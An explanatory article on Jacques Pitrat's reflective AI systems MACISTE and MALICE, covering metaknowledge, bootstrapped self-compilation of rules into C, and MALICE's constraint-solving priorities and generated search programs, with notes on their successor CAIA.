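# Jacques Pitrat's reflective systems MACISTE and MALICE, and what CAIA took from them

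## What were MACISTE and MALICE, and why did Pitrat build them?

MACISTE and MALICE are artificial intelligence programs by the French researcher Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019). MACISTE, which Pitrat began in the early 1980s, holds its knowledge as rules and translates them into C programs, including the rules that describe how to translate. MALICE is the problem solver inside MACISTE. A user gives it some unknowns and the conditions they must meet, and it searches for values that meet all the conditions. Pitrat wanted AI systems to take over part of the work of designing AI systems, and he later carried MALICE into CAIA, his "artificial AI researcher".

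Pitrat trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and took up AI in 1960, four years after the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. According to Ganascia's *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat* (2020), Pitrat worked at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, from 1967 to 2000 and supervised about seventy theses. His own 1966 thesis was on programs that prove theorems and already dealt with theorems about theorems.

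### Why AI should help to build AI

Pitrat believed in strong AI, meaning systems that would surpass human cognitive abilities. On his web page about CAIA, which Prade and Haton (2022) quote in *L'œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, he wrote that the field's slow progress struck him, and that he had come to doubt whether human intelligence could manage so difficult a task alone. The only outside help he could see was AI itself, so he thought people would have to use existing AI systems to build the ones they wanted.

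That statement comes from the CAIA years, but the reasoning is much older. *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l'IA* (Porcheron, 2022) traces it to 1979, when Pitrat replied to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher well known for criticizing AI. Many researchers were then about to spend a decade on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Pitrat doubted that these rules could be collected successfully. He argued that much of what specialists know is unconscious and has to be triggered by a problem, so they cannot simply list it on request. Programs would therefore have to discover knowledge themselves, which would require knowledge about how to find it.

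The second difficulty Pitrat saw was that a program with a great deal of knowledge written into its instructions would be too large to debug or modify. He thought the author should instead be able to supply the knowledge in bulk and add or remove pieces freely. Something then has to work out how to use that knowledge efficiently, and Pitrat proposed another program of the same kind, with knowledge about how to use knowledge. This proposal already outlined the plan for MACISTE.

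In 2001 Pitrat put the case in more practical terms in "MALICE, notre collègue" ("MALICE, our colleague"), the opening paper of the workshop volume by Pitrat, Starynkevitch and colleagues (2001), *Colloque Metaconnaissance de Berder, 19-21 septembre 2001*. When a researcher designs everything, he wrote, one may ask whether the intelligence belongs to the system or to its designer. He also argued that people are good at inventing concepts but poor at running hundreds of experiments, analysing them and adjusting parameters, because they lack the time and patience. A computer does not have these limits, so he thought researcher and system should work together from the design stage on.

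Pitrat used the history of Rolling Stone, a Sokoban program by Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer, to show how much of the work a program might do. In Sokoban, a player pushes stones through a maze onto goal squares. The first version of Rolling Stone solved none of 90 test problems. Adding a table of positions already seen raised the score to five. Preferring to move the same stone twice in a row lowered it to four, but the designers thought the idea was sound, kept it, and confirmed on the finished program that it helped. Recognising some hopeless positions early brought the score back to five, treating certain runs of pushes as a single move raised it to 17, and favouring positions where such runs apply raised it to 24. The largest gain came when the program learned patterns from its own failures on small parts of the maze, which doubled the score to 48. Further changes brought it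 to 57.

Pitrat drew a general principle from each step, such as "start with functions as simple as possible". The episode of the lost problem gave him a principle about principles, which was to keep a sound idea despite a small loss but check later that it is worthwhile. He recognised most of the principles from his own work in different domains, and concluded that a program could choose from the same stock of methods when it built a solver for a new kind of problem. This is suggestive, but he drew the principles from a success whose order of steps he already knew. A program starting afresh would have to decide which principle to try next, which is a good part of the designer's skill.

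### Declarative knowledge and metaknowledge

Everything in this plan depends on how one writes the knowledge down. Declarative knowledge states something without fixing when or how to use it. Procedural knowledge fixes the steps. Pitrat had a neat example in a 1982 paper, which Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2021) quote in *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat*. Take the declaration

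A = ADD(B, C)

The equation A = B + C has four uses. If B is 3 and C is 4, a system can add them to get 7 for A. It can also subtract C from A to find B, or B from A to find C. If it already has all three values, it can check them and detect a contradiction, as when A is 9, B is 3 and C is 4.

Pitrat later shortened the notation to A = B + C, which looks exactly like an instruction in the C programming language but means something else. The C instruction adds B and C and stores the result in A, overwriting its previous value. It never computes B or exposes a contradiction, so a programmer who wants those uses must write code for each one separately and decide where it goes.

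The rules of MALICE are declarative in the same sense. A rule in Pitrat's 2001 paper permits the system to take certain actions when certain conditions hold, but does not require it to take them. The system therefore needs metaknowledge to choose among the permitted actions. *Représentation des métaconnaissances* quotes Pitrat's definition of metaknowledge as knowledge about knowledge rather than about the elements of a particular domain such as mathematics.

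Porcheron gives two simple examples of metaknowledge: a rule with fewer conditions than another is easier to evaluate, and a rule with fewer conclusions is less interesting to evaluate. Both are if-then rules about rules, so a system can apply them with the same machinery it uses for other rules. They can conflict when a rule has both fewer conditions and fewer conclusions, so the system needs more knowledge to weigh them. Metaknowledge for discovering things is harder to find. In his lectures, Pitrat used an example from the American researcher Douglas Lenat: if a concept involves a set, look at the cases where the set is very small or very large. For the set of divisors of a whole number, the "very small" case leads to the prime numbers.

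### Bootstrapping and reflection

Bootstrapping, *amorçage* in French, means using the present version of a system to help build a better one. Pitrat argued that this is not circular because each version helps to make the next, so no version has to be used before it exists. Baron and Grandbastien (2022), in *Introduction (FR)*, their preface to a memorial issue on Pitrat, recall that he liked the example of hammers, which people use to make better hammers.

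The standard case in computing is a compiler, a program that translates another program into code a machine can run. Suppose that someone wants to write the compiler for a language L in L itself. The steps, as Porcheron sets them out, are these:

1. Write, in machine code, a compiler for a small part of L.
2. Use that small part to write a compiler for a larger part.
3. Run the first compiler on the second, which yields a working compiler for the larger part.
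4. Repeat until the compiler covers all of L.

Pitrat applied the method to rules. A simple starter engine runs rules in the order their author wrote them, and is used to help build an engine that chooses a good order itself. The author can then stop ordering the rules and write them more declaratively.

Porcheron tried this in his 1990 thesis under Pitrat. He wrote about 500 metarules for compiling rules, 100 of them for the starter language, and got good speeds on an expert system's rules. Pitrat told him that this was very good and that he must now apply the metarules to themselves. Porcheron did so with about forty of them. After this self-compilation, they ran much faster than under a conventional engine. They even ran a little faster than the starter version, which was less declarative and had the advantage of an order set by hand. The system had made its existing knowledge run faster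 but had not added to it, since Porcheron had written all the metarules himself.

Pitrat hoped for much more. In a 1995 article he wrote that progress would be slow at first, that each advance would speed up later ones, and that AI should eventually do most of the work of building its own final state. The compiler analogy does not support this hope, because a compiler that has already translated itself will produce the same compiler if it does so again. Any further gain has to come from a better text to translate, and for the acceleration Pitrat had in mind, the system would have to write that text too. According to Porcheron, Pitrat always stressed that it was extremely difficult to find the minimal set of metaknowledge about learning needed to start the process. He gave no timetable, and Ganascia notes that his hopes rested on people learning to program machines properly, not only on faster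 hardware.

A reflective system, in Pitrat's sense, applies its knowledge to itself. In a passage that Prade and Haton reproduce, he distinguished two ways MACISTE does this. It uses metaknowledge to compile its knowledge, including that metaknowledge. It also "can" observe its own behaviour, so that it "will be able to" improve itself if it detects errors or inefficiencies. Pitrat's wording presents observation as a current ability and the resulting improvement as a future one.

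Programmers often use "reflection" in a narrower sense. In some programming languages, a running program can inspect, and sometimes change, the interpreter that is executing it, but this access doesn't include knowledge of how to use it. Pitrat sought that knowledge, such as how to compile a particular rule or which series of failed attempts points to an earlier bad choice.

### Problems in the style of ALICE

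A self-improving system needs a task to improve at, and Pitrat came to test his mainly on constraint problems, in which variables must be given values that satisfy every stated condition. Examples include timetabling and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. His model was ALICE, a general solver by his former student Jean-Louis Laurière. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, describes the problems ALICE accepts as finding an x in a given finite set X that satisfies the constraints K(x).

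ALICE's language represents such a problem as links to be drawn from the elements of a starting set to the elements of a target set. Each set has a minimum and a maximum degree, which limit how many links each of its elements may have. For an ordinary function, every starting element has exactly one link (minimum and maximum degree 1), and the target elements have no fixed limits. The user then adds constraints, mostly algebraic.

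Here is a tiny problem. Give the letters A, B and C different values from 1 to 3 so that A + B = C and A < B. In ALICE's terms:

- The starting set is {A, B, C} and the target set is {1, 2, 3}.
- Each letter has exactly one link, and each number has at most one.
- The constraints are A + B = C and A < B.

At first there are nine possible links. Two different numbers from the set add up to at least 3, so C must be 3, and the links from C to 1 and 2 are removed. Each number can have only one link, so the links from A and B to 3 are removed too. Finally, A < B rules out A = 2 and B = 1. The three remaining links give the solution, A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. The problem statement contains none of these steps, and the person who wrote it did not have to mention that A + B = C could be used to find a lower limit for C.

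Laurière's approach appealed to Pitrat because it was general, and he saw little intelligence in a program without generality. He also thought that generality had practical benefits. In his notes to Laurière's 1996 report *Programmation de contraintes ou programmation automatique ?*, he observed that someone adds a method to ALICE because one problem obviously calls for it, and ALICE then appropriately applies it to other problems where a person would not think of it. His favourite example was reasoning about remainders after division.

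### Three names and their dates

MACISTE is the whole reflective system, including its rules, compiler and editor. MALICE is the problem solver within it. CAIA (*Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle*) came later and contains MALICE as one of five agents, according to Pitrat's *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (2008). The main texts are listed below by date.

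| Year | Text | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Pitrat's conference paper on a language for declarative knowledge | The ADD example |
| 1986 | Pitrat's talk in Montpellier | MACISTE and metaknowledge |
| 1990 | *Métaconnaissance, futur de l'intelligence artificielle* (book) | Metaknowledge in general, with MACISTE's bootstrapping as a case |
| 1993 | *Penser autrement l'informatique* (book) | Chapter 12: ALICE rebuilt inside MACISTE |
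| 1996 | "Implementation of a reflective system" | MACISTE |
| 1996 | A research report whose title counts its own letters | The search for sentences that describe themselves |
| 2001 | "MALICE, notre collègue" | MALICE, and plans for its future |
| 2008 | *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* | CAIA |

In the 1986 talk, as Quinqueton remembers it, Pitrat wanted to gradually replace the instructions in an expert system's inference engine, the ordinary program that applies its rules, with declarative knowledge. One could then measure progress by giving the program a half-life, like a radioactive isotope's, equal to the time it takes to halve the number of instructions.

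Accounts of when each system began differ somewhat. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti date the start of MACISTE to 1982, the year of the ADD paper, whereas Baron and Grandbastien write that Pitrat began putting that paper's ideas into MACISTE in 1983 and presented the system in 1985. They also write that he spent the last thirty years of his life on CAIA, which would mean he started it in about 1989, when he was clearly working on MACISTE. Most likely, MACISTE gradually grew into CAIA, as Starynkevitch and Chakravarti describe, and people used the later name for the whole effort.

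MALICE is harder to date. Cazenave (2019), in *Jacques Pitrat l'Intelligence Artificielle et les Jeux*, dates it to 1995–2009. Yet the 1993 book describes a solver inside MACISTE that uses ALICE's metaknowledge, and Pitrat reported in his preface to Laurière's report that its results were comparable to ALICE's. He does not call it MALICE there, but it was probably MALICE's ancestor or an early, unnamed version. The detailed account of how MALICE works dates from September 2001, so a feature Pitrat described then may not have been present in the solver of 1993 or 1995.

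## How did MACISTE compile its own knowledge?

MACISTE had to translate all its rules into C, including the rules that did the translating. In *Implementation of a reflective system*, Pitrat (1996) explained that he started this circular process by bootstrapping. He gave the system its metaknowledge first in a crude form and then in more and more declarative forms.

The crude form is necessary because a computer can't run a declarative rule until something has determined when to use it. In MACISTE the compiling rules determine this, but at the start nothing could run the compiling rules themselves. Pitrat therefore used a simple starter engine that followed an order set by the author. According to Porcheron, the engine also accepted fewer kinds of condition than the final language did, so the author had to write the first compiler within these limits. That compiler could then compile a less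 limited successor.

One of Porcheron's own metarules illustrates what such a compiler contains. If rule R1 adds facts of a kind that rule R2 tests for, the metarule records that R1 influences R2. Suppose a rule makes your friend's friend your friend too, if that person is over 20. The rule both adds and tests for friendships, so it influences itself, and an engine without safeguards could loop. Porcheron's compiler collected all these influences in a graph and used it to order the rules.

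According to Starynkevitch and Chakravarti, MACISTE apparently began as a logic engine for mathematical proofs, made up of a few thousand lines of C that Pitrat wrote by hand. By spring 2001, MACISTE was generating all of its own C code that it needed to run.

### MATCH and CREATE

A rule that compiles other rules has to take expressions apart and build new ones. MACISTE stores its knowledge as linked triples of numbers in three large arrays. Anyone writing compiling rules directly in terms of these triples would have to remember which link leads to a rule's conditions and which number stands for which word.

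*Speaking about and Acting upon Oneself* (1996), a report from Pitrat's laboratory, presents two functions that spare the author this work. Both take a description of some knowledge in mathematical notation. MATCH analyses existing knowledge against the description, and CREATE builds new knowledge from it. They are most useful together. In a made-up example, MATCH could recognise any expression of the form X := MOD(Y, Z), where MOD gives the remainder after division, and note what X, Y and Z stand for. CREATE could then build the equivalent C instruction, X = Y % Z.

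MACISTE used MATCH and CREATE throughout, to define declarative knowledge, turn it into procedures, interpret it and display it. MACISTE's unit of knowledge is the expertise, a named packet of rules, and the expertises that compile MATCH and CREATE also use them. The circle therefore appears again on a small scale, and some cruder means of analysing and building expressions must have come first.

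### From rules to C: the greatest common divisor

The most detailed outside look at the compiler's output comes from the programmer Basile Starynkevitch, whose study appears in the 2001 workshop volume by Pitrat and colleagues. His first example was the expertise PGCD, named after the French for "greatest common divisor" (*plus grand commun diviseur*). It takes two whole numbers, A and B, and finds the largest number that divides both. It uses Euclid's method, which repeatedly replaces the larger number by a remainder. In words, its four rules are:

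1. If B is greater than 1 and A is at least B, call A "XX" and B "YY".
2. If A is greater than 1 and less than B, call B "XX" and A "YY".
3. Let H be the remainder when XX is divided by YY.
4. If H is 0, the result is YY. If H is greater than 1, the result is whatever PGCD gives for YY and H. Otherwise the result is 1.

MACISTE compiled this into two C functions, PGCD0 (30 lines) and PGCD1 (20 lines), because PGCD is called in two ways. Four other pieces of knowledge call it with A and B, either of which may be larger, so PGCD0 has to compare them. PGCD also calls itself, in rule 4, with XX and YY already known. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so in this call the larger number always comes first, and PGCD1 leaves out rules 1 and 2.

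This saving depends on MACISTE's record of every place that uses an expertise, which it prints at the end of the expertise's listing. Starynkevitch thought reflection mattered most to the compiler here. An ordinary compiler that handles one file at a time lacks a complete record, because files it hasn't processed may call the same function differently.

The compiler also removed the recursion, that is, the rule's use of PGCD within PGCD. A function that calls itself normally has to store its place so that it can carry on after the answer comes back. In rule 4 nothing remains to be done after the answer comes back, so there is no need to store anything. PGCD1 simply overwrites its two numbers and jumps back to the division:

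`V2=V3; V3=H; goto l1;`

V2 and V3 are the compiler's names for the current XX and YY, and l1 marks the line with the division. With A = 48 and B = 18, PGCD0 first applies rule 1, which sets XX to 48 and YY to 18.

| Function | Division | Remainder H | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGCD0 | 48 by 18 | 12 | H is greater than 1, so call PGCD1 with 18 and 12 |
| PGCD1, first pass | 18 by 12 | 6 | H is greater than 1, so jump back with 12 and 6 |
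| PGCD1, second pass | 12 by 6 | 0 | H is 0, so the result is 6 |

PGCD1 hands 6 back to PGCD0, which returns it to the original caller.

The rules contain no special case for A or B being 1. Neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies in that case, so XX and YY have no values and rule 3 has nothing to divide. Only the last part of rule 4 is left, which gives 1. In PGCD0, this chain has become a direct jump to the instruction R=1.

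Pitrat briefly described to Starynkevitch the expertises that do the compiling. C starts the work and calls CB, which sometimes splits the expertise into segments. ORB turns the rules into graphs, CAN determines the type of each variable, CF merges the graphs, and CE writes the C code. The generated code uses only a small part of the C language, with `goto` for nearly all control flow and no floating-point arithmetic. It passes arguments through a stack that MACISTE manages itself. Functions call each other through a numbered table, where PGCD1, for example, is number 605. MACISTE can therefore write a new function while it is running, have it compiled, load it and add it to the table.

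PGCD is a good test of how declarative the rules were. Its rules find a divisor from two numbers but cannot work backwards from the divisor, so they are less flexible than the equation A = B + C, which a system can use to find any of its three values. They do leave some things to the compiler, such as working out the two ways of calling PGCD. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti describe an expertise as an unordered set of rules, and in PGCD the variables determine the order, since computing H requires XX and YY, and computing the result requires H. But EDITE, the expertise that handles the user's commands, contains the words DABORD ("first") and ENDERNIER ("last"), which look like instructions about order. Pitrat wrote in 2001 that MACISTE's formalism was only partly declarative. He had moved the system's code from C into rules, but some of the rules were still close to procedures.

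### Regenerating the whole system

Starynkevitch spent about twenty hours on a spring 2001 version of MACISTE, using a Linux PC with a 1.2 GHz processor. Pitrat had given him 1,328 generated C files and a data file of about 27 megabytes with all of MACISTE's knowledge. Starynkevitch compiled the C files with a single command in a little over three minutes, which gave him a working system.

He then put the program in a new directory with only two data files and typed `u`, the command to regenerate everything. MACISTE wrote 1,154 C files totaling 138,904 lines. Generating and compiling them took six minutes of wall-clock time. The new set was smaller than the one Pitrat had delivered, which Starynkevitch suspected was because some of the delivered files were temporary.

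MACISTE had over 750 expertises. The compiler turned most of them into one or two functions each, but INTERP and TRI became 19 each. A few got no function of their own because the compiler copied their contents directly into the code that used them. Half of the generated files had 68 lines or fewer.

Starynkevitch found it remarkable that one man had built a system comparable in size to the work of whole teams, such as the OCaml compiler, with about 140,000 lines. The comparison somewhat overstates how much Pitrat wrote, because MACISTE generated its C code from his rules. Starynkevitch once got MACISTE to print several hundred expertises, in a listing of 10,520 lines. If the listing was nearly complete, each line of rules had become about 13 lines of C. That is still a very large number of rules for one person to write and keep consistent.

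MACISTE relied on some software that it had not generated:

- the kernel of the Linux operating system
- some twenty functions from two standard libraries, mostly for reading and writing files, handling interruptions and loading new code
- the C compiler gcc, which turns C into instructions for the processor
- a few small system commands, such as the one that gives the date.

Pitrat disliked this dependence. Starynkevitch reports that he often called the operating system and the C compiler black boxes that one ought to get rid of. In a later book, Pitrat wrote that CAIA used two programs it had not written, gcc and Linux. He also told Starynkevitch that CAIA did not depend much on gcc because it used so little of the C language. Starynkevitch (2020) disagreed in *From CAIA to RefPerSys*. He found that CAIA's code triggered about 80% of gcc's optimisation passes, the stages in which the compiler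 makes a program faster, and estimated that CAIA would lose perhaps 30% of its performance without them. Even simple C code can need a lot of work from the compiler, such as deciding which of dozens of variables to keep in the processor's few fast registers, and MACISTE's rules contained no knowledge of how to do this.

Starynkevitch thought that MACISTE could do without gcc fairly easily if Pitrat accepted slower programs. He estimated that about a hundred simple rules would be enough to produce machine code directly, though it would run at a half or a third of the speed. But gcc took more than a twentieth of a second to compile even one of the shortest C files, so it made no sense to use it for a function that would run for only a few milliseconds. He advised Pitrat to keep generating C and add the option of generating machine code directly.

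### Code that only Pitrat could follow

Starynkevitch admired the system but could make little sense of most of it. His example is ALCTV, an expertise with only two rules. He printed the rules and the C function that MACISTE had made from them, and said he had no idea what they were for.

A little of ALCTV can be understood. Its second rule checks that a certain character is not a blank and that a certain word is POUR, French for "for". The C code represents the blank as 32 and POUR as −3049. MACISTE's record also shows that only one expertise, EDIPB, uses ALCTV. According to a comment in the later CAIA listings, EDIPB is for editing problems. So ALCTV probably helps to read the part of a problem statement that begins with "for". A one-line explanation would have made that clear. Starynkevitch's main request was that every expertise have a description of what Pitrat had meant it to do, and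 he noted that only Pitrat could write it.

Starynkevitch found the interface just as hard. The user typed one-letter commands on a line, and MACISTE answered most typing errors with a beep. There was no help command. By the time he wrote his paper, he could no longer find the sequence of keys that had printed the long listing of expertises. He was not sure that even a year of full-time study would let him contribute to the system, and he had not managed to understand its most important parts, including the compiler and MALICE.

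Pitrat had warned Starynkevitch about this. He had built MACISTE to try out his ideas about metaknowledge, not for other people to use, and the editor was good enough for him. Starynkevitch accepted that Pitrat had chosen to spend his time on other expertises. This is a fair defence of the interface, but a weaker one of the missing explanations. Declarative knowledge was attractive partly because people could add, remove or change pieces of it freely, but only someone who remembered the purpose of ALCTV could do that safely with it. Pitrat later partly addressed the criticism. The CAIA listings that Starynkevitch and Chakravarti printed have short English comments beside some commands, although the names are as cryptic as before.

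The obscurity also limits the evidence. Starynkevitch could count the files and time the regeneration, but he had not had time to understand the compiling rules, so he could not judge how good they were.

### What does regenerating all the code prove?

Starynkevitch started from a directory with no C files, so the regenerated ones had to come from the stored knowledge and the running program. This shows that MACISTE's rules contained a working description of its own compiler. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a post about AI systems that write programs, Monperrus writes that any language implementation that can compile itself is expressive enough to describe its own behaviour.

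Self-compilation was also useful in practice. If Pitrat found a better way to translate some kind of condition, he could change the compiling rule and type one command to apply the improvement to every function in the system, including the compiler. In CAIA, he had to regenerate all the code even to enlarge the memory, because the program fixed the size of its arrays in advance.

Recompiling doesn't guarantee that each version is better than the one before. The compiler translates mistakes in the rules too, and would spread a bad change as thoroughly as a good one. PGCD contains a small mistake, at least by the usual definition. The greatest common divisor of 5 and 0 is 5, but the code returns 1 because it treats 0 like 1. Pitrat may never have needed this case, but MACISTE could have regenerated itself any number of times without correcting the mistake, because nothing in the process compares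 the rules with what PGCD is supposed to compute.

To show improvement, one would have to run two versions on the same tasks and compare their speed and answers. In his thesis, Porcheron compared speed by timing his compiling rules before and after they had compiled themselves. Starynkevitch regenerated a single version once and did not compare its performance with an earlier one. He also noticed that the generated code never called the standard C functions for measuring computing time, functions he thought would be useful to a system that observes itself.

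Regenerating a compiler may not reproduce it exactly. When Starynkevitch and Chakravarti had CAIA regenerate the C files for EDITE, the new files differed slightly from the old ones. They do not say how, and the differences may have been harmless changes in numbering. In MACISTE, Pitrat had a way to check for such differences. He kept older versions of the system in separate directories, and one of the editor's commands ran the standard program `diff`, which lists the lines that differ between two files. He still had to decide for himself which file was better.

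## How did MALICE solve problems with programs it wrote itself?

MALICE used two kinds of C program, and MACISTE's compiler helped to produce both. Small programs applied its solving rules, and MALICE had them ready before it started on a problem. It could also write a search program for one particular problem while it was solving it. Pitrat described how this worked in September 2001, in "MALICE, notre collègue", his paper in the workshop volume by Pitrat and colleagues. He divided the solver into five parts:

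- rules that make progress towards a solution
- action sequences, which list the rules to consider when a given event occurs
- knowledge for choosing where to branch when deduction is not enough
- an expertise that writes search programs
- a general mechanism that runs all of this.

### Rule R6

Pitrat's main example of a rule was R6, which detects that an equality cannot hold. It finds a contradiction when an upper bound for one side, SUP(X), is less than a lower bound for the other, INF(Y).

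In the equation A + B = C + D, for example, A and B might each be anything from 1 to 5, and C and D anything from 4 to 9. A + B is at most 10 and C + D is at least 8, so R6 finds no contradiction. If another rule then removes 3, 4 and 5 from A's values, A + B is at most 7, and R6 reports a contradiction without trying any values for the four unknowns.

The bounds do not have to be exact. If A and B must also be different, their largest sum at the start is 9, but a quick calculation that ignores this gives 10. Because 10 is still a valid upper bound, using it in R6 will never lead to a false contradiction, though R6 may miss a real one. Pitrat suggested starting with bounds that were quick to calculate and working out better ones only when the two sides were close.

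Better bounds can matter a lot. Pitrat's undated slides *Le système CHERCHEUR* give an example with a different rule, in which five different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 16. If A is one of them, the other four add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so A is at most 6. If the numbers could repeat, the other four might add up to as little as 4, and the bound on A would be 12, which is useless because A is already at most 9.

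R6 contains no information about when to use it. Three events can make it worth trying, and MALICE has a separate C program for each.

| Event | What the program starts from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A new constraint appears | The constraint | Takes its two sides and makes the comparison both ways round |
| The largest possible value of an unknown falls | The unknown | Finds a constraint containing it and compares the upper bound of its side with the lower bound of the other |
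| The smallest possible value of an unknown rises | The unknown | Finds a constraint containing it and compares the lower bound of its side with the upper bound of the other |

One general program could do all three jobs, but it would repeat comparisons whose results could not have changed. When A's maximum falls, constraints without A are unaffected, and in A + B = C + D only the upper bound of A + B can change. The program for a falling maximum therefore makes only the comparison whose result may be new. MALICE generated these versions itself. As soon as an action sequence contained a new way of calling a rule, MALICE translated the rule into MACISTE's language, and MACISTE's compiler translated that version into C.

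### When to try a rule

Pitrat thought that much of an expert's skill lay in knowing what to do in each situation without wasting time on useless attempts. He used action sequences to give MALICE a similar ability. They respond to seven kinds of event, including the start of a problem, a contradiction, a new constraint, the removal of a possible link and a change in an unknown's smallest or largest possible value. A sequence mostly specifies which rules MALICE should consider and with what priority. It may also contain conditions, for example to treat constraints with a single unknown separately.

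There are seven priority levels, from very low to very high. When a new constraint R appears, this formula sets the priority of R6:

`LOG CARVAR(R) [2 : @ELEVE] [15 : @TRESBAS]`

CARVAR(R) is the number of unknowns in R. The priority is high (ELEVE) for two unknowns and falls along a logarithmic curve to very low (TRESBAS) for 15. Fewer unknowns make the bounds quicker to calculate and a contradiction more likely. Above 15 the formula gives no value, because the chance of success is tiny. If the seven levels are equally far apart, the curve works out roughly as follows:

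| Unknowns in the constraint | Priority of R6 |
|---|---|
| 2 | high |
| 3 | fairly high |
| 4 | medium |
| 6 | fairly low |
| 10 | low |
| 15 | very low |

Pitrat chose curves with few parameters so that the system could easily create, examine and change them.

An action sequence can also make MALICE "consider considering" a rule (*envisager d'envisager*). This saves work, though Pitrat admitted that it might look superfluous. Suppose A appears in 30 constraints and its largest possible value falls by 1. R6 might now apply to any of the 30, though such a small change makes that unlikely. MALICE adds a single reminder that it may later consider R6 for A, instead of calculating 30 priorities and putting 30 trials in the queue. The reminder's priority depends only on how far the maximum fell, from very low for a fall of 1 to very high for 14 or more. If MALICE keeps finding more promising work,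 it may never need to look at the 30 constraints.

Other rules create new constraints, and the saving can be larger for these rules. One of them finds a limit for each term of an equality. Applied to A + B = C + D with the original ranges, it gives a maximum of 10 − 4 = 6 for C. An equality with ten terms on each side allows 20 applications of this rule, and each can add a constraint that MALICE must then deal with.

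In *Intégration de Mécanismes de Réécriture dans un Système de Satisfaction de Contraintes*, a thesis from Pitrat's laboratory, Liret (2000) met the same danger with a more conventional solver. The test problem was the magic square, a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. The solver easily completed a 4×4 square but could hardly complete a 6×6 one. Adding a constraint on the sum of all the cells helped enormously, even though it follows from the existing constraints. Most other constraints derived by combining the original ones made performance collapse, even on a 3×3 square. A solver that deduces new constraints therefore needs some way to hold most of them back, and MALICE used its priorities for this.

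The general mechanism that ties everything together is simple. MALICE stores all the waiting trials and always runs the one with the highest priority. If the trial causes an event, the matching action sequence may add more trials. In the first example, where A's maximum fell from 5 to 2, it would work like this:

1. The fall triggers an action sequence, which adds a reminder about R6. A fall of 3 gives the reminder a middling priority.
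2. When the reminder reaches the top, MALICE finds the constraints that contain A. R6 gets a medium priority for A + B = C + D because there are four unknowns, and the size of the fall raises it by about one level.
3. When this trial reaches the top, MALICE runs the program for a falling maximum, which compares 7 with 8 and reports a contradiction.
4. The contradiction is itself an event. If MALICE has not yet made any choices, the problem has no solution. Otherwise it goes back to its last choice and tries the next possibility.

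### Choosing where to branch

When deduction isn't enough, MALICE splits the problem into cases. It can try each value of an unknown, divide the unknown's range in two (X ≤ 5 or X > 5), or take the alternatives of an "or" constraint one at a time. A bad choice can multiply the work, because each case may need to be split again.

Laurière described two basic guides in his 1996 report. One is to pick the unknown with the fewest values left, and the other is to pick the unknown linked to the most others. They often lead to different choices. MALICE had many more guides of this kind, and each one produced pairs of numbers. In each pair, the interest is how good a choice looks from one point of view, and the importance is how much that point of view should count.

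Pitrat gave two examples of these guides. The first is that an unknown is more interesting if many constraints contain it. Interest rises from low for one constraint to very high for 20, and the guide's importance is fairly low. The second is that an unknown is more interesting if it appears in a short equality. Interest falls from very high for an equality with two unknowns to very low for one with 15, and the guide's importance is fairly high. This second guide produces a separate pair of interest and importance values for each equality.

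Suppose that A appears in six constraints, three of which are equalities with 2, 5 and 10 unknowns. With equally spaced levels again, A gets roughly these pairs:

| Source of the pair | Interest | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Six constraints contain A | fairly high | fairly low |
| Equality with 2 unknowns | very high | fairly high |
| Equality with 5 unknowns | medium | fairly high |
| Equality with 10 unknowns | low | fairly high |

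MALICE then combines the pairs into a single value for A, does the same for every other choice, and takes the choice with the highest value. Pitrat based this method on a 1987 thesis by S. Pinson about judging the credit risk of companies. He did not give the formula for combining the pairs, so it is unclear whether the long equality in this example would count against A or just add little in its favour.

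### Leaving the rest to a search program

Reasoning about how to rule out possibilities sometimes takes more time than it saves, because a program could quickly check all the ones that remain. Pitrat wrote that a system should be intelligent enough to notice when intelligence is useless. In such cases, MALICE could write a combinatorial program, compile it and run it.

Pitrat credited the approach to Jean-Yves Lucas and Laurière. Lucas built SIREN for his 1989 thesis, which Laurière supervised. Like ALICE, SIREN began by deducing what it could. When it could deduce nothing more, it wrote a single program to search the remaining possibilities. In his notes to Laurière's report, Pitrat described its results on a problem posed by M. Schützenberger. A systematic search would have had nearly 400 million end points, while SIREN's program had only 3,822 and ran in a few hundredths of a second. ALICE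 found all 42 solutions with just 64 end points, which Pitrat considered more elegant.

Laurière's system Rabbit could write several programs for one problem. It branched like ALICE until it estimated that further deduction would yield little, wrote a program for that part of the search, and then resumed deduction using the program's results.

Laurière tested Rabbit on a robot that must pick up ten objects in a workshop and put each in its proper place by the shortest route, without carrying more than 60 kilos at a time. Deduction works badly on this problem because the distances are all small. A partial route rarely exceeds the best total found so far until it is nearly complete, so Rabbit can't reject it early. Without writing programs, Rabbit took 38 minutes and 38,643 choices to find the best route. When allowed to write them, it wrote five and finished in about nine minutes, making 1,782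 choices itself. This is a good test because the same system solved the same problem both ways, and the nine minutes include the time spent writing and compiling the programs.

The report also explains how Rabbit organised a search program. Such a program can use a constraint only as a test, once all the unknowns in it have values, so it should complete the most demanding constraints first. Rabbit gave each type of constraint a weight, such as 100 for an equality, 30 for "at most" and 2 for "different", and divided it by the number of unknowns in the constraint. A + B = C + D would get 25, and A ≠ B would get 1.

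Equalities allow a further saving, because the program can calculate the last unknown. In a layout problem, Rabbit had the constraint

top − bottom = 10 − 7 × orientation

where the orientation is 0 or 1. If the top is at 25, only 15 and 22 work for the bottom, and the program can reject any other value without trying an orientation.

Pitrat did not describe MALICE's search programs in this much detail, but he wrote that MALICE always worked with its rules for a while first. The rules removed possible values and added constraints, which made the search smaller and helped MALICE put the unknowns in a good order. His account suggests that MALICE used one program per problem, as in SIREN, rather than switching repeatedly, as in Rabbit.

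MALICE also had to keep some control over a program once it was running, so it added points in the code where the program would regularly check for an order to stop. If there was one, the program reported its progress and then stopped.

The main obstacle to using such programs more often was compile time, since even a small one took several seconds in 1996. Pitrat thought that a system writing machine code directly would be fast enough to write dozens of tailored programs for a single problem.

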